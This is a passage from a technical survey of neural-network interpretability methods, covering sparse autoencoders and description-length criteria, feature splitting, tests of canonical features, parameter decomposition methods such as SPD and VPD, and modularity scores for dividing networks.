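The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second penalises features for being active, and λ sets the size of the penalty. L0 is hard to reduce through the small adjustments made in training because it changes only in whole steps. Early sparse autoencoders therefore penalise L1, the sum of the feature activations, which also makes the activations too small. A TopK autoencoder needs no penalty because it keeps only the k highest scores on each input. BatchTopK instead fixes the average number of active features over a batch of inputs, and JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each feature. Transcoders have the same parts, but the first term of their loss is ‖y − x̂‖², where y is the layer's output.

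The autoencoder's loss doesn't depend on how later layers use x. In the example, the first two directions could also reconstruct (3, 4) exactly, with activations of 3 and 4, but L0 would be 2 and L1 would be 7, compared with 1 and 5 for the third direction alone. If the first direction stands for "blue" and the second for "square", the loss is lower with a single "blue square" feature, whether or not the network treats blue squares as a unit. Leask and colleagues describe the same effect with three colours and three shapes. Each coloured shape needs two active features from a dictionary of the six colours and shapes, but only one from a dictionary of the nine combinations.

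To read such a dictionary as the network's ontology, we have to assume the linear representation hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, the network stores each concept as a fixed direction, the distance along that direction is the concept's strength, and an activation vector is the sum of a few such contributions.

### Fewer features or fewer bits

In 2024, when sparse autoencoders were already popular, Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, proposed choosing between them by description length. They use a two-part code, in which the sender transmits the decoder once and then the active features for each token (a word or piece of a word). With enough tokens, the decoder adds almost nothing to the cost per token. The remaining cost is at most about

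L0 × (B + log₂ D)

where D is the number of features in the dictionary and B is the number of bits for each activation. Each active feature takes log₂ D bits to identify and B bits to give its strength.

They applied this to GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, with B set to 7. They compared an existing dictionary with two extremes: sending the raw activations, and using a separate dictionary entry for every possible text of 128 tokens.

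| Description | L0 | Dictionary size | Bits per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse dictionary | 65 | 25,000 | 1,405 |
| Raw activations | 768 | none | 5,376 |
| One entry per possible text | 1 | 50,257¹²⁸ | 2,006 |

Ayonrinde and colleagues report 13,993 bits for the last row, which is 7 times 1,999. Their own formula instead adds 1,999 bits to identify the entry and 7 for its strength, giving about 2,006. The sparse dictionary still gives the shorter description, but by a factor of about 1.4 rather than 10.

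Sparsity alone would select the last row, because no description can have an L0 below 1. The dictionary in that row is a list of memorised texts and explains nothing. Its true description length is also far above 2,006 bits per token, because it has too many entries for any amount of data to spread out the bits needed to describe the decoder.

The comparison with raw activations is less secure. Ayonrinde and colleagues acknowledge that the sparse dictionary captures only 93% of the variance, while the other two descriptions are exact. The remaining 7% corresponds to errors about a quarter as large as the activations. Correcting each of the 768 errors to the original precision might take around 5 bits, which would use up nearly all of the saving. So the dictionary is a short description of the activations only if we can ignore errors of that size.

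### Splitting and absorption

When researchers train a larger dictionary on the same network, several narrower features often replace a broad one. This is called feature splitting. In one early case, a feature for base64, a way of writing data as text, split into separate features for letters, digits and encoded text. Splitting can reveal a real distinction, but it can also produce dozens of features for the letter P in different contexts.

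Ayonrinde and colleagues use a small model to work out when splitting saves bits. Suppose that concepts A and B are each present on 10% of inputs, and that each is either on or off. One dictionary has a feature for A and a feature for B, and both features are active when both concepts are present. A split dictionary has three features, for A alone, B alone and both together, and at most one is active on any input. Both dictionaries reconstruct every input exactly.

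The split dictionary always has the lower L0. To find its cost in bits, we add up the costs of the separate features. A feature that is on with probability p takes an average of

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits, which is 0.469 when p is 0.1.

| How A and B occur | Dictionary | L0 | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently (together on 1% of inputs) | A and B | 0.20 | 0.938 |
| | Split | 0.19 | 0.954 |
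| Together on 8% of inputs | A and B | 0.20 | 0.938 |
| | Split | 0.12 | 0.685 |

When the concepts are independent, sparsity favors splitting but description length doesn't. When they occur together on more than about 2.5% of inputs, both criteria favor splitting.

These description lengths assume that we encode the state of each feature separately. Ayonrinde and colleagues require this so that a person can understand each feature without checking the others, a property they call independent additivity. If we used a single code for all the features, the two dictionaries would need the same number of bits, because they distinguish the same four cases. Both would need 0.938 bits for independent concepts and 0.680 bits for concepts that occur together on 8% of inputs. Whether to split therefore depends on a rule about how people should read the dictionary, as well as on the data.

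A related problem, absorption, arises when one concept includes another. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) describes an example from earlier work, in which a feature for words starting with L can stay off for "lion" because the dictionary also has a feature for that word. If the "lion" direction already contains the "starts with L" direction, the autoencoder can leave the general feature off and use one fewer active feature. Someone relying on the general feature's label could then wrongly conclude that the network had not detected the first letter.

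Ayonrinde and colleagues suggest a hierarchical code, in which we send "animal" first and "bird" only if "animal" is on. Suppose that 10% of inputs mention an animal and half of those animals are birds. The hierarchical code takes 0.569 bits per input, while separate features for birds and other animals take 0.573. The saving is tiny here, but the hierarchical code is always shorter. It also has a higher L0, averaging 0.15 active features per input instead of 0.10, so a sparsity criterion would favor the separate features.

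They also tried their criterion on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. They trained sparse autoencoders with different dictionary sizes and L0 values, kept those with the same reconstruction error, and calculated the description length of each. Small dictionaries with a high L0 learned features that looked like dots and fragments, while very large dictionaries with a low L0 learned features that looked like whole digits from the dataset. The autoencoder with the shortest description was in between, and its features looked like pen strokes that could belong to several digits. These autoencoders were trained on images, not on the activations of another network. The experiment therefore shows that minimizing description length can find reusable parts in data, but not whether a network trained on those images would use the same parts.

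### Changing the size and the seed

If sparse features were the network's own units, we would expect different dictionaries to contain the same ones. Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic, meaning that no unit breaks down into smaller ones. They tested for completeness by moving features between dictionaries of different sizes, mostly on GPT-2. For example, they added features one at a time from a dictionary of 1,536 features to one of 768. Features that closely resembled existing ones tended to make the reconstruction worse, because the same information was then counted twice. Features with no close match, such as one that responded to the phrase "make sure", tended to improve it. This means the smaller dictionary was missing some information, rather than just grouping it more coarsely.

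"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" tests whether features are atomic by training one sparse autoencoder on the directions of the 49,152 features in another's dictionary. The new autoencoder had 2,304 features and used about four of them to reconstruct each direction. A feature for Albert Einstein broke down into features for science, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with E. Given descriptions of a feature's components, a language model picked the correct feature from five candidates 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

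This is good evidence that many of the features are combinations. But the second autoencoder explained only 55% of the variance in the directions. It also used the same sparsity criterion as the first, so we have no more reason to think its components are the network's real units. Leask and colleagues conclude that researchers should choose a dictionary size to suit the task.

Paulo and Belrose trained two TopK autoencoders on the same layer of Pythia-160M, a small language model, changing only the random seed that sets the starting weights. Both autoencoders saw the same data in the same order, and each learned a dictionary of about 32,000 features. Paulo and Belrose then matched features across the two dictionaries to make the pairs as similar as possible. They counted a pair as shared if the two features' encoder directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 and their decoder directions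 did too, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones. Only 42% of the features were shared. For dictionaries of 131,000 features trained on the larger Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%.

Even with nine copies trained from different seeds, about 35% of the features in a typical dictionary had no match in any of the others. Some of these were easy to interpret, such as one for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Autoencoders with an L1 penalty shared more features across seeds than TopK ones did, and earlier studies of smaller L1 dictionaries had found that over 90% of features were shared. Longer training increased the overlap, and larger dictionaries reduced it. The criterion of low error and low L0 therefore leaves many candidates, much as the search for circuits did in the XOR network, and which one a researcher reports depends partly on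 the random seed.

### Random networks and random dictionaries

Researchers often defend a dictionary by pointing out that people can understand its features. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested whether this shows that a network learned the features. They trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on copies with random weights. A language model wrote a description of each sampled feature, then used it to judge which highlighted words in new examples activated the feature.

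In many settings, especially with larger models, the scores for trained and random networks were similar. The scores fell nearly to chance in a control where each word received fresh random numbers every time it appeared. A likely reason for the similarity is that text is itself sparse, since most words and topics are rare, and a random network can preserve that sparsity. In chess, where useful concepts needn't be rare, earlier research found much more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones.

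Heap and colleagues did find a difference between trained and random language models. In trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, which suggests that they were more abstract, while in random models they mostly continued to respond to one word or a few. The study therefore shows that a high average readability score isn't enough to tell us that sparse autoencoders have found what a network has learned, not that they fail to find it.

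A newer test randomises the dictionary and leaves the network unchanged. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, began with artificial data, building vectors of 100 numbers from 3,200 known directions. They used about 20 directions per vector and made some directions much more common than others. Four types of autoencoder each captured 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the directions, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. Almost all the recovered directions were among the most common. When every direction was equally common, TopK found 99.9% of them and the other three found almost none.

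They then trained dictionaries on real language models while holding some parts at or near their random starting values. In one version, each feature's direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random start. This version nearly matched ordinary training on readability (0.87 against 0.90) and on picking out known concepts (0.69 against 0.72), and matched it on a test that changes one fact about a subject while leaving others alone (0.73 against 0.72).

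The constraint in that version leaves plenty of room for learning. A direction can keep a similarity of 0.8 with its starting point and still reach 0.6 with a new target, while two random directions in this model typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Dictionaries with completely fixed random directions did worse, capturing 58% of the variance instead of 85% and scoring about 0.6 on the editing test. But some of their scores were close enough to those of trained dictionaries to cast doubt on the benchmarks. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate sparse autoencoders, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm".

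### The shapes that a dictionary can find

The shapes of concepts may explain part of the disagreement between dictionaries. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) shows that each type of encoder restricts where in activation space a feature can be active. A ReLU or JumpReLU feature is active on one side of a flat boundary, so it can isolate a concept only if a flat boundary separates that concept from everything else. TopK compares features with one another and can separate concepts by angle, but it uses the same number of features on every input, which suits concepts that all have the same number of dimensions.

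Hindupur and colleagues tested this on artificial clusters of points, each representing a concept. They scored features by F1, which is 1 when a feature is active on all of a concept's examples and nothing else. ReLU and JumpReLU autoencoders scored 1 on a cluster that a flat boundary could separate and no more than 0.5 on one that it couldn't. In a second test, with clusters of between 6 and 126 dimensions, TopK explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when k was larger than the cluster's number of dimensions. Their own autoencoder, SpaDE, activates features according to their distance from the input, and it scored 1 on both clusters in the first test. But SpaDE is based on the assumption that distance separates concepts, and they don't claim that it is the best choice for every network.

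Real language models seem to contain concepts that aren't single directions. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found that days, colours, temperatures and years lie along curved surfaces, or manifolds, in Llama 3.1 8B. When they moved an activation gradually from the average for Wednesday to the average for Thursday, the model's predictions also changed gradually, which is evidence that the model uses the curve.

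An ordinary dictionary has to cover such a curve with many overlapping features, each active on one part of it, and there are many ways to divide up the curve. Bhalla and colleagues argue that this could explain why dictionaries differ between seeds, since the different divisions may be equally valid. On this view, it is a mistake to interpret each feature separately. They tried to recover whole curves by grouping features that tend to be active together or to exclude one another. They found known concepts such as colour and temperature, and a new one for uncertainty in scientific measurements. They still regard the grouping as an unreliable workaround, because many features respond to a mixture of things.

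In *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues (2026) build curved shapes into the dictionary from the start. An ordinary encoder takes a weighted sum of activations. Theirs multiplies pairs of activations together first, so a single feature can respond to an ellipsoid or another curved region. On a small Qwen 3.5 model, features that combined several directions gave better reconstructions than features limited to one. One of these multi-direction features responded to years, and another distinguished the "for" in "for example" from other uses of the word.

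Dooms and colleagues also compared autoencoders that differed only in how strongly training encouraged sparsity. Individual features agreed by only 15–50%, but the subspaces they covered agreed by more than 90% when the sparsity levels were similar. This supports the idea that dictionaries can divide up the same structure in different ways. It also limits what we can attribute to the network, because a shared subspace doesn't determine which concepts it contains. They suggest asking less about which division is true and more about which one people can best interpret. They leave it to future work to ablate the features and see whether the model depends on them.

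### The case for atomic features

*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) defends sparse dictionaries with a proof. It assumes that every activation vector is an exact sum of at most K features from a list of M, that the features' directions are distinct enough for us to recover the features, and that every combination of K features occurs with varied strengths. Under these assumptions, no other dictionary of this kind can reproduce the activations with a lower maximum number of active features. Any smaller dictionary that reproduces them exactly must use at least 2K features on some inputs.

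This differs from feature splitting, where a different dictionary was sparser because A and B were only ever on or off, so they always combined in the same proportions. If their strengths vary freely, a combined feature fits only one proportion. In the earlier example, the "blue square" direction reconstructs (3, 4) by itself but needs another feature to reconstruct (3, 1). Whether sparsity finds the right units therefore depends partly on how much the strengths of real features vary.

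Peng and colleagues also prove that, with a suitable L0 and under further conditions on the data, a dictionary too small to hold all the true features should still contain approximately the most common ones. Larger dictionaries should keep those and add rarer ones. They tested this on two embedding models, which turn text into vectors, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features. About 70% of the features in dictionaries of roughly 4,000 had a match in every larger dictionary. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared 26–59% of their features, compared with at most 15% for a standard method without sparsity. In some cases a broad feature disappeared as the dictionary grew, as in ordinary splitting, but returned in even larger dictionaries alongside the narrower ones.

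These results are compatible with most of the evidence against canonical features. Korznikov and colleagues also found that dictionaries recover the most common directions first, and Paulo and Belrose found more agreement between smaller dictionaries. A core of common features may well be stable while the rest depend on the seed and the training method. But the core may be small. Seventy percent of 4,000 features is about 2,800, or 2% of the largest dictionary, though more features may persist across the larger dictionaries.

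Stability also doesn't show that a network uses a feature. If the regularities of text can produce readable features in a random network, they might produce stable ones there too. To attribute these features to what a network has learned, we would want them to be more stable in trained networks than in random ones, and to pass tests of mechanistic faithfulness.

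## Splitting the weights into mechanisms

Sparse dictionaries describe activations, the inputs and outputs of a network's computations on particular texts. In its *Paper Summary* of one alternative, the interpretability company Goodfire points out that knowing what the activations stand for doesn't explain how the network computed them. The weights determine that computation, so some researchers try to split up the weights instead.

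Splitting the weights also avoids a problem with transcoders, which are usually wider than the layers they replace and can produce the right output in ways that those layers can't. If the parts add up to the original weights, every combination of them is a possible setting of the original network. But there are infinitely many ways to split the weights, so we still need a simplicity criterion. The criterion used here counts how many parts matter on each input.

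### Parts that read one direction and write another

The weights between two layers form a matrix, or grid of numbers. Researchers usually split it into a sum of rank-one matrices, each written u vᵀ. Each one measures how far the incoming activations point in the direction v and adds that amount of the direction u to the output.

*Making sense of parameter-space decomposition*, an introduction to the subject, describes a toy network that compresses five inputs into two hidden numbers and then tries to restore all five. Usually only one input is on. Two rank-one parts are enough to build the first weight matrix, but most inputs would then need both. Parameter decomposition favors five parts, one for each input, because each input then needs only one part, even though there are more parts in total.

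A mechanism can also consist of several rank-one parts. Suppose a network stores the time of day as an angle, like the hand of a clock, and has a mechanism that adds three hours. Two rank-one parts that always work together can rotate the hand. A transcoder would need separate features for many different times.

### Four requirements

In the most developed version of the method, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, ask for a decomposition with four properties:

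- The parts sum to the network's weights.
- As few parts as possible matter on any one input.
- On each input, we can remove the parts that don't matter, fully or partly and in any combination, without changing the output.
- Each part involves as little computation as possible.

Without the last property, we could call the whole network one part and stop.

The rule about removing parts in any combination is stricter than one that only considers removing them all together. In the two-neuron XOR network, the output is h₁ − 2h₂. Suppose we treat the multipliers 1 and −2 as separate parts. When both inputs are on, the first term adds 2 and the second subtracts 2, so the output is 0, and it stays 0 if we remove both parts. But removing only the −2 changes the output to 2, and removing only the 1 changes it to −2, so both parts matter under the stricter rule.

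### From APD to VPD

Apollo Research (2025) introduced the earliest of these methods, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD). Each part was a complete set of weights for the network. For each input, APD used gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to small changes, to estimate which parts mattered most. It then ran the network with only the top k parts and trained them to reproduce the original output. In discussing the method, Apollo Research explains that a part counts as inactive only if turning it down by any amount, including fully off, leaves the output unchanged.

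APD found the known mechanisms in several toy networks, but it was hard to use on anything larger. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, point out that each part took up as much memory as the whole network, that the method worked only for a narrow range of k, and that gradients are often a poor guide to what matters. Their own method, SPD, uses rank-one parts. It also trains a helper function to predict each part's causal importance g, from 0 (we can remove it) to 1 (we can't). During training, SPD multiplies each part by

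m = g + (1 − g) r

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. If g is 1, then m is 1 and the part stays as it is. If g is 0, m can take any value from 0 to 1. The decomposed network has to give the original output anyway, and a penalty on g pushes the helper to mark as few parts as possible as important.

Random choices of r rarely include the worst combination. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained a language model's decomposition using only random ablation, they could find ablations of supposedly unimportant parts that made the output worse than random. Their 2026 method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), therefore adds an adversary, which is an optimiser that adjusts r step by step to make the output as wrong as possible. VPD minimises

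L = β₁L_adv + β₂L_rand + β₃L_imp + β₄L_freq + β₅L_Δ

| Term | What it measures | β |
|---|---|---|
| L_adv | Change in the output under the worst masks m that the adversary finds | 0.5 |
| L_rand | Change in the output under random masks | 0.5 |
| L_imp | Σ gᵖ over all parts, averaged over positions in the text | 0.0002 |
| L_freq | Σ gᵖ log₂(1 + n) over all parts, averaged over positions | 0.0001 |
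| L_Δ | Mean squared size of Δ, the difference between the original weights and the sum of the parts | 10⁷ |

The change in the output is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of predictions are identical. The exponent p falls from 2 to 0.4 during training. As p approaches 0, L_imp approaches L0, the number of parts in use. In L_freq, n is the sum of gᵖ for one part over a batch of text, which is roughly the number of positions where that part matters.

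L_freq is included because a rank-one matrix can still combine two unrelated mechanisms. Suppose a part matters at 500 positions in a batch, and we could replace it with two parts that each matter at 250. L_imp is the same either way, but the L_freq total, before averaging, falls from 500 × log₂ 501 ≈ 4,484 to 2 × 250 × log₂ 251 ≈ 3,986, so VPD favors the split.

Bushnaq and colleagues chose this formula largely by trial and error, but they also give a reason for it based on description length. A small error in a part does damage at every position where the part matters, so a part that is used often must be specified more precisely. If the damage grows with the square of the error, doubling the number of those positions adds half a bit to the description of each number in the part.

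### What VPD found in a small language model

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million weights. They left out the embeddings, which convert between words and vectors, and decomposed the remaining 28 million weights. Of the 38,912 rank-one parts available, about 10,000 ended up live, and an average of 205 of those were in use at each position.

Many parts had a recognisable role, such as responding to the word "it" or to verbs like "is" and "seems". They often spanned several attention heads, the units built into a transformer to move information between words. One pair of parts directed attention to recent words in several heads at once, and this attention disappeared from all of them when the researchers removed the pair's contribution. Studying one head at a time would have split this mechanism into pieces.

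To test another part's role, they edited its output so that the model would complete every emoticon as a surprised face, and the edit worked. They had picked this task because it seemed to involve only a few parts. Ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples had fewer side effects than the edit.

How much of the model's performance the decomposition keeps depends on which parts are left on:

| Parts left on | Prediction loss | Training compute recovered |
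|---|---|---|
| Original network | 2.71 | 100% |
| All parts, without Δ | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unimportant parts reduced at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only parts with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only parts with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The last column gives the share of its training that the original network needed to reach the same loss. With only the roughly 205 important parts at each position, the model predicts text about as well as it did 12% of the way through training. That is a considerable drop in performance, although Bushnaq and colleagues note that the equivalent figure was only 10% when an earlier sparse autoencoder replaced a single layer of GPT-4.

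They also compared VPD with transcoders. With the usual training for each method, VPD had a lower loss for the same number of active units. This advantage disappeared when they trained the transcoders on the model's final output, as VPD is. The best transcoders then added as little as 0.18 to the loss, compared with 0.32–0.42 for VPD. But those transcoders had been trained with the original activations as inputs. When they received activations that other transcoders had already altered, they added about 3 to the loss, while VPD's result hardly changed. This suggests that the transcoders had learned to keep the loss low in the setup they were trained in, rather than to reproduce the layers' own computation.

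VPD also seems to avoid the feature splitting that occurs in dictionaries. When Bushnaq and colleagues ran it with half, twice and four times as many available parts, the number of live parts stayed about the same. Only 2.7% of the parts in a small VPD decomposition had more than one close match in a large one, compared with 57.0% of transcoder features.

The count of live parts is the better evidence, because VPD's parts often don't have even one close match in another run. A close match meant a cosine similarity above 0.5 between the directions that two parts write. Across random seeds, the average similarity between a part's direction and its best match was 0.48, compared with 0.81 for transcoders with the usual training. So VPD finds a similar number of parts each time, but the parts themselves differ. Bushnaq and colleagues doubt that consistency across seeds matters as much as mechanistic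 faithfulness, and suggest that a network may have many equally good decompositions. If so, VPD's criteria don't make the mechanisms identifiable.

### The princess and her crown

Given "The princess lost", the model assigns a probability of 0.586 to "her" as the next word. Bushnaq and colleagues kept the parts fixed and searched twice for the ones that matter for this prediction. In one search they removed everything outside the chosen set, and in the other they also tested the set against random and adversarial ablations.

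| | Chosen parts with their own masks | Random ablations | Adversarial ablations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6-part graph | 0.895 | 0.969 | below 0.0005 |
| 150-part graph | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |

The six-part graph is easy to read. Four parts carry the information that the princess is female from "princess" to "lost". The other two respond to "lost" and make a pronoun more likely. The graph also works on a similar sentence about a lady. Removing one of the four parts from the full model changes its top prediction to "his", so the graph contains something the model uses.

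But these six parts give "her" a higher probability than the full model does, which should make us suspicious. With everything else off, nothing in the network favors a different word. The adversary can turn on parts that favor other words and leave off the parts that normally suppress those words, and the probability of "her" then falls to almost zero. Random ablations didn't reveal this problem. A search that used random ablations to choose the parts found a 14-part graph that failed the adversarial test just as badly.

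The smallest sufficient graph therefore shows which parts can produce "her" on their own. To explain why the model predicts "her", we also need the parts that deal with the alternatives, and searching for the smallest graph favors leaving them out. Bushnaq and colleagues believe that the same problem affects much of the research that finds circuits by switching off the rest of a network. The XOR circuits with zero error had passed only this kind of test.

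The 150-part graph isn't complete either, since "her" falls from 0.586 to 0.443 under adversarial ablation. Nobody has worked out what all of its parts do. The adversary may not account for all of the difference in size. In a matching experiment on "The prince lost his crown", the smaller graph again had six parts and the larger one had 160, but the search for the smaller graph penalized keeping parts twenty times as strongly.

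The prince graphs do help explain the pronouns. The two larger graphs share 95 parts, but the prince graph lacks the parts that carry femaleness. When the researchers ran the princess sentence using only the six parts from the prince graph, the model predicted "his". This suggests that the model uses male pronouns by default.

### How much robustness to ask for

The any-combination rule is necessary because, without it, we could make up a separate part for every text in the training data. Each part would reproduce the network's output on its own text and count as unimportant on all others. Like the dictionary with one entry for every possible text, this decomposition would be as sparse as possible, but it would only be a lookup table that we could build without looking inside the network.

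The lookup table passes if the test only removes all the unimportant parts at once, but it fails if the test can remove any combination of them, because leaving on the part for one text would disturb the output on another.

The rule should also let us combine explanations. If one set of parts explains the output on one text and another set explains the output on a second, the two sets together should give the right output on both. We could then build an account of the whole network from explanations of single predictions.

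VPD satisfies the rule only approximately. The divergence from the original predictions was 0.83 after 20 steps of the adversary's search, 3.8 after 80 steps and 40.2 after 320, so some combinations of supposedly unimportant parts change the output drastically.

Requiring complete robustness would be too strict, however, because when a network holds many circuits in superposition, the unused ones still add a little noise. If 10,000 unused parts each add or subtract 0.01 at random, most of this cancels out, and the total is typically about 1 in magnitude. An adversary that removes every negative contribution and keeps every positive one can raise the total to about 50. The network would then fail the test even if the decomposition had correctly identified every circuit.

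To prevent this, Bushnaq and colleagues evaluate VPD with an adversary that has to use the same ablation for a whole batch of texts, so it can exploit a systematic fault but can't adjust to the noise on a single text. They don't have a full answer to how much robustness is enough, but suggest considering which ablations people are likely to make in practice. That is sensible for editing a model, but then which parts count as the network's mechanisms depends partly on what someone plans to do with them.

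VPD is also limited by the compute it needs and by its assumption that different inputs use different parts. A commenter on the forum post *Linkpost: Interpreting Language Model Parameters* notes that VPD would have trouble separating circuits in the same layer if the network used all of them at every position of every text. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026), which proposes a competing method and applies it to the much larger Qwen-3-8B, reports that VPD's parts become uninterpretable in larger models and work poorly for editing.

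Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026), in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, reduce the computation needed by decomposing only what a network uses on chosen inputs and putting everything else into one large catch-all part. They extracted the parts of a four-block transformer that handle CSS, a language for styling web pages, with about 7% of the computation used to decompose the whole network. In a 12-block transformer, they removed and rewired memorised sequences with very little effect on the network's behaviour on other inputs.

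### Short descriptions of weights and of computations

Sparse dictionaries are optimized to give a short description of the activations, while VPD is optimized for a short description of the weights in use. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that they really want a short description of the computation, for which the weights are "merely a proxy measure". They have no general way to measure how simple a part's computation is, and no reason to think that their penalties are the best substitutes.

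In the two-neuron XOR network, the shortest description of the input weights contains neither of the concepts we used to explain the network. Both neurons multiply the inputs by 1 and 1, so a single rank-one part describes all of these weights. It computes a + b and sends the result to both neurons. The offset and the cut-off at zero then turn this sum into the two concepts, "at least one input is on" and "both are on".

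The graphs for the princess sentence have a similar gap. They record how strongly one part influences another on that sentence, but not the function that connects them, so we can't calculate the output from a graph alone.

Description length also comes into deciding which rank-one parts belong to the same mechanism. Bushnaq and colleagues group parts to minimise

Σ s (log₂ k + α × rank)

where the sum is over the groups, s is the number of positions where a group matters, k is the number of groups, and its rank is the number of rank-one parts it contains. Larger groups reduce the number of bits needed to list what is active, but they make each active group longer to describe. The constant α sets the balance. With 10,000 parts that are all equally common, it pays to merge two of them if α is 1 and each matters at more than about 13% of the positions where the other does. If α is 10, the threshold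 is about 60%. Bushnaq and colleagues didn't tune α carefully and mostly studied the parts without grouping them, so their results don't tell us how many mechanisms the model has.

### Networks with sparse weights

Another approach is to train a network whose weights are easier to describe. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes language models trained with most weights kept at zero, so that each neuron connects to only a few others. Their circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of dense models with a similar loss. The paper also tests whether the circuits are necessary, by removing them and leaving the rest of the network in place. This is a useful addition to testing whether they are sufficient, but unlike VPD, it doesn't search for the worst combination of ablations.

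A circuit found in a sparse model may not show how a dense model does the same task, so the researchers also trained "bridges" that translate between the two models' activations.

Sparse Weight Decomposition instead looks for sparse weights in an existing network. It approximates each weight matrix as the product of two matrices that are mostly zeros, and treats the coordinates between them as the units of the circuit. When it replaced a single matrix, it preserved the network's behavior about as well as a transcoder did, with less than 1% of the training data. Its circuits also needed fewer units and connections for the same performance in models as large as Qwen3.5-27B.

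The number of zeros in a matrix depends on the coordinates. If we rotate the axes we use to describe a layer's activations, a matrix that was mostly zeros will usually lose most of them, even though it represents the same operation. A rank-one part remains rank-one after any rotation. So preferring sparse weights means treating some axes as more natural than others, while VPD's preference for rank-one parts doesn't.

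A nonzero weight may do nothing useful. An article in the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online series of interpretability research, traces how a one-layer transformer completes the word "ACETYLCHOLINE". Many weights contribute to the prediction, but it is unclear which help the model in some context and which only add noise it can tolerate.

In 2026, researchers tested how often a single weight has a clear purpose in two sparse and two dense transformers. They had a language model briefly describe the inputs on which removing a weight changes the network's predictions, then checked the description on new text. More of the weights were interpretable in the sparse transformers than in the dense ones, and the gap grew when the researchers discarded unreliable descriptions. But only 12 to 31% of the weights in a sparse transformer had one short description that identified their purpose.

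## Modularity

Single weights rarely have a clear purpose, so it makes sense to look for larger units. A module is a group of parts that interact more with one another than with the rest of the system. If a network consists of modules, we can study each one while mostly ignoring the others. As a simplicity criterion, modularity favors the decomposition with the weakest interactions between groups, even if each group is complicated inside.

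### Scoring a division into modules

To compare divisions, we can draw the system as a graph in which nodes stand for parts and links for interactions. In 2004 the physicists Mark Newman and Michelle Girvan introduced a score for this, called Q:

Q = Σ [l/L − (d/2L)²]

The sum is over the modules, and L is the number of links in the whole graph. For each module, l is the number of links inside it and d is the number of link ends attached to its nodes. The first term is the share of all links that fall inside the module. The second is the share we would expect if the links connected nodes at random while each node kept the same number of links.

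Suppose the graph is two triangles with one link between them, so L is 7. Each triangle has 3 internal links and 7 link ends, six from its own links and one from the link to the other triangle. Treating the triangles as modules gives

Q = 2 × [3/7 − (7/14)²] = 5/14 ≈ 0.36

If we take the corner where one triangle meets the link and put it in the other triangle's module, Q falls to 0.12. If we treat the whole graph as one module, Q is 0.

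This agrees with what we see in the drawing, but modularity can go wrong in larger graphs. Fortunato and Barthélemy, in *Resolution limit in community detection*, describe a ring of 30 groups. Each group has five nodes that all link to one another, and a single link connects it to the next group. Keeping the groups separate gives a Q of 0.876, but merging them in pairs gives 0.888. If the ring has only 20 groups, their formulas give 0.859 for separate groups and 0.855 for pairs. Any two neighbouring groups have the same links in both rings, but in the longer ring we would expect fewer than one link between them by chance, so the one link they have looks like evidence that they belong together.

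Maximising Q can therefore merge modules with fewer than about √(L/2) internal links, which is roughly 700 in a graph with a million links. Some versions of Q have an adjustable resolution, but *Limits of modularity maximization in community detection* (Lancichinetti and Fortunato, 2011) shows that low settings merge small modules and high settings split large ones. When the modules vary enough in size, no setting avoids both errors. This is a serious problem for interpretability because we don't know in advance how large a network's mechanisms are.

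### Clusters of neurons

A high score doesn't mean much by itself, because random graphs can also score well by chance. In *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021) therefore compared trained networks with copies whose weights they shuffled within each layer. They treated neurons (or groups of neurons called channels, in image networks) as nodes and the sizes of the weights as link strengths.

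Their score, the n-cut, adds up the fraction of each group's connection weight that leads outside the group, so lower values mean clearer modules. For the two triangles it is 1/7 + 1/7, or about 0.29. They divided each network into 12 groups, so an n-cut of 12 would mean that all the weight crossed between groups.

| Network | n-cut | n-cut after shuffling |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, plain training | 10.02 | 10.17 |
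| Handwritten digits, dropout and pruning | 8.35 | 9.25 |
| Handwritten digits, L1 penalty and pruning | 10.06 | 2.72 |
| Small photographs, plain training | 8.19 | 3.82 |
| Small photographs, dropout and pruning | 6.34 | 7.98 |
| ResNet-50, a large image classifier | 4.13 | 4.19 |

Dropout switches off random neurons during training, pruning removes most of the weights, and an L1 penalty pushes weights towards zero. In four of the six rows, the trained networks are more modular than their shuffled copies, but often only slightly. Even in the second row, about 70% of the connection weight crosses between groups, compared with 77% after shuffling. An earlier version of the work, *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), describes the trained networks as "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense".

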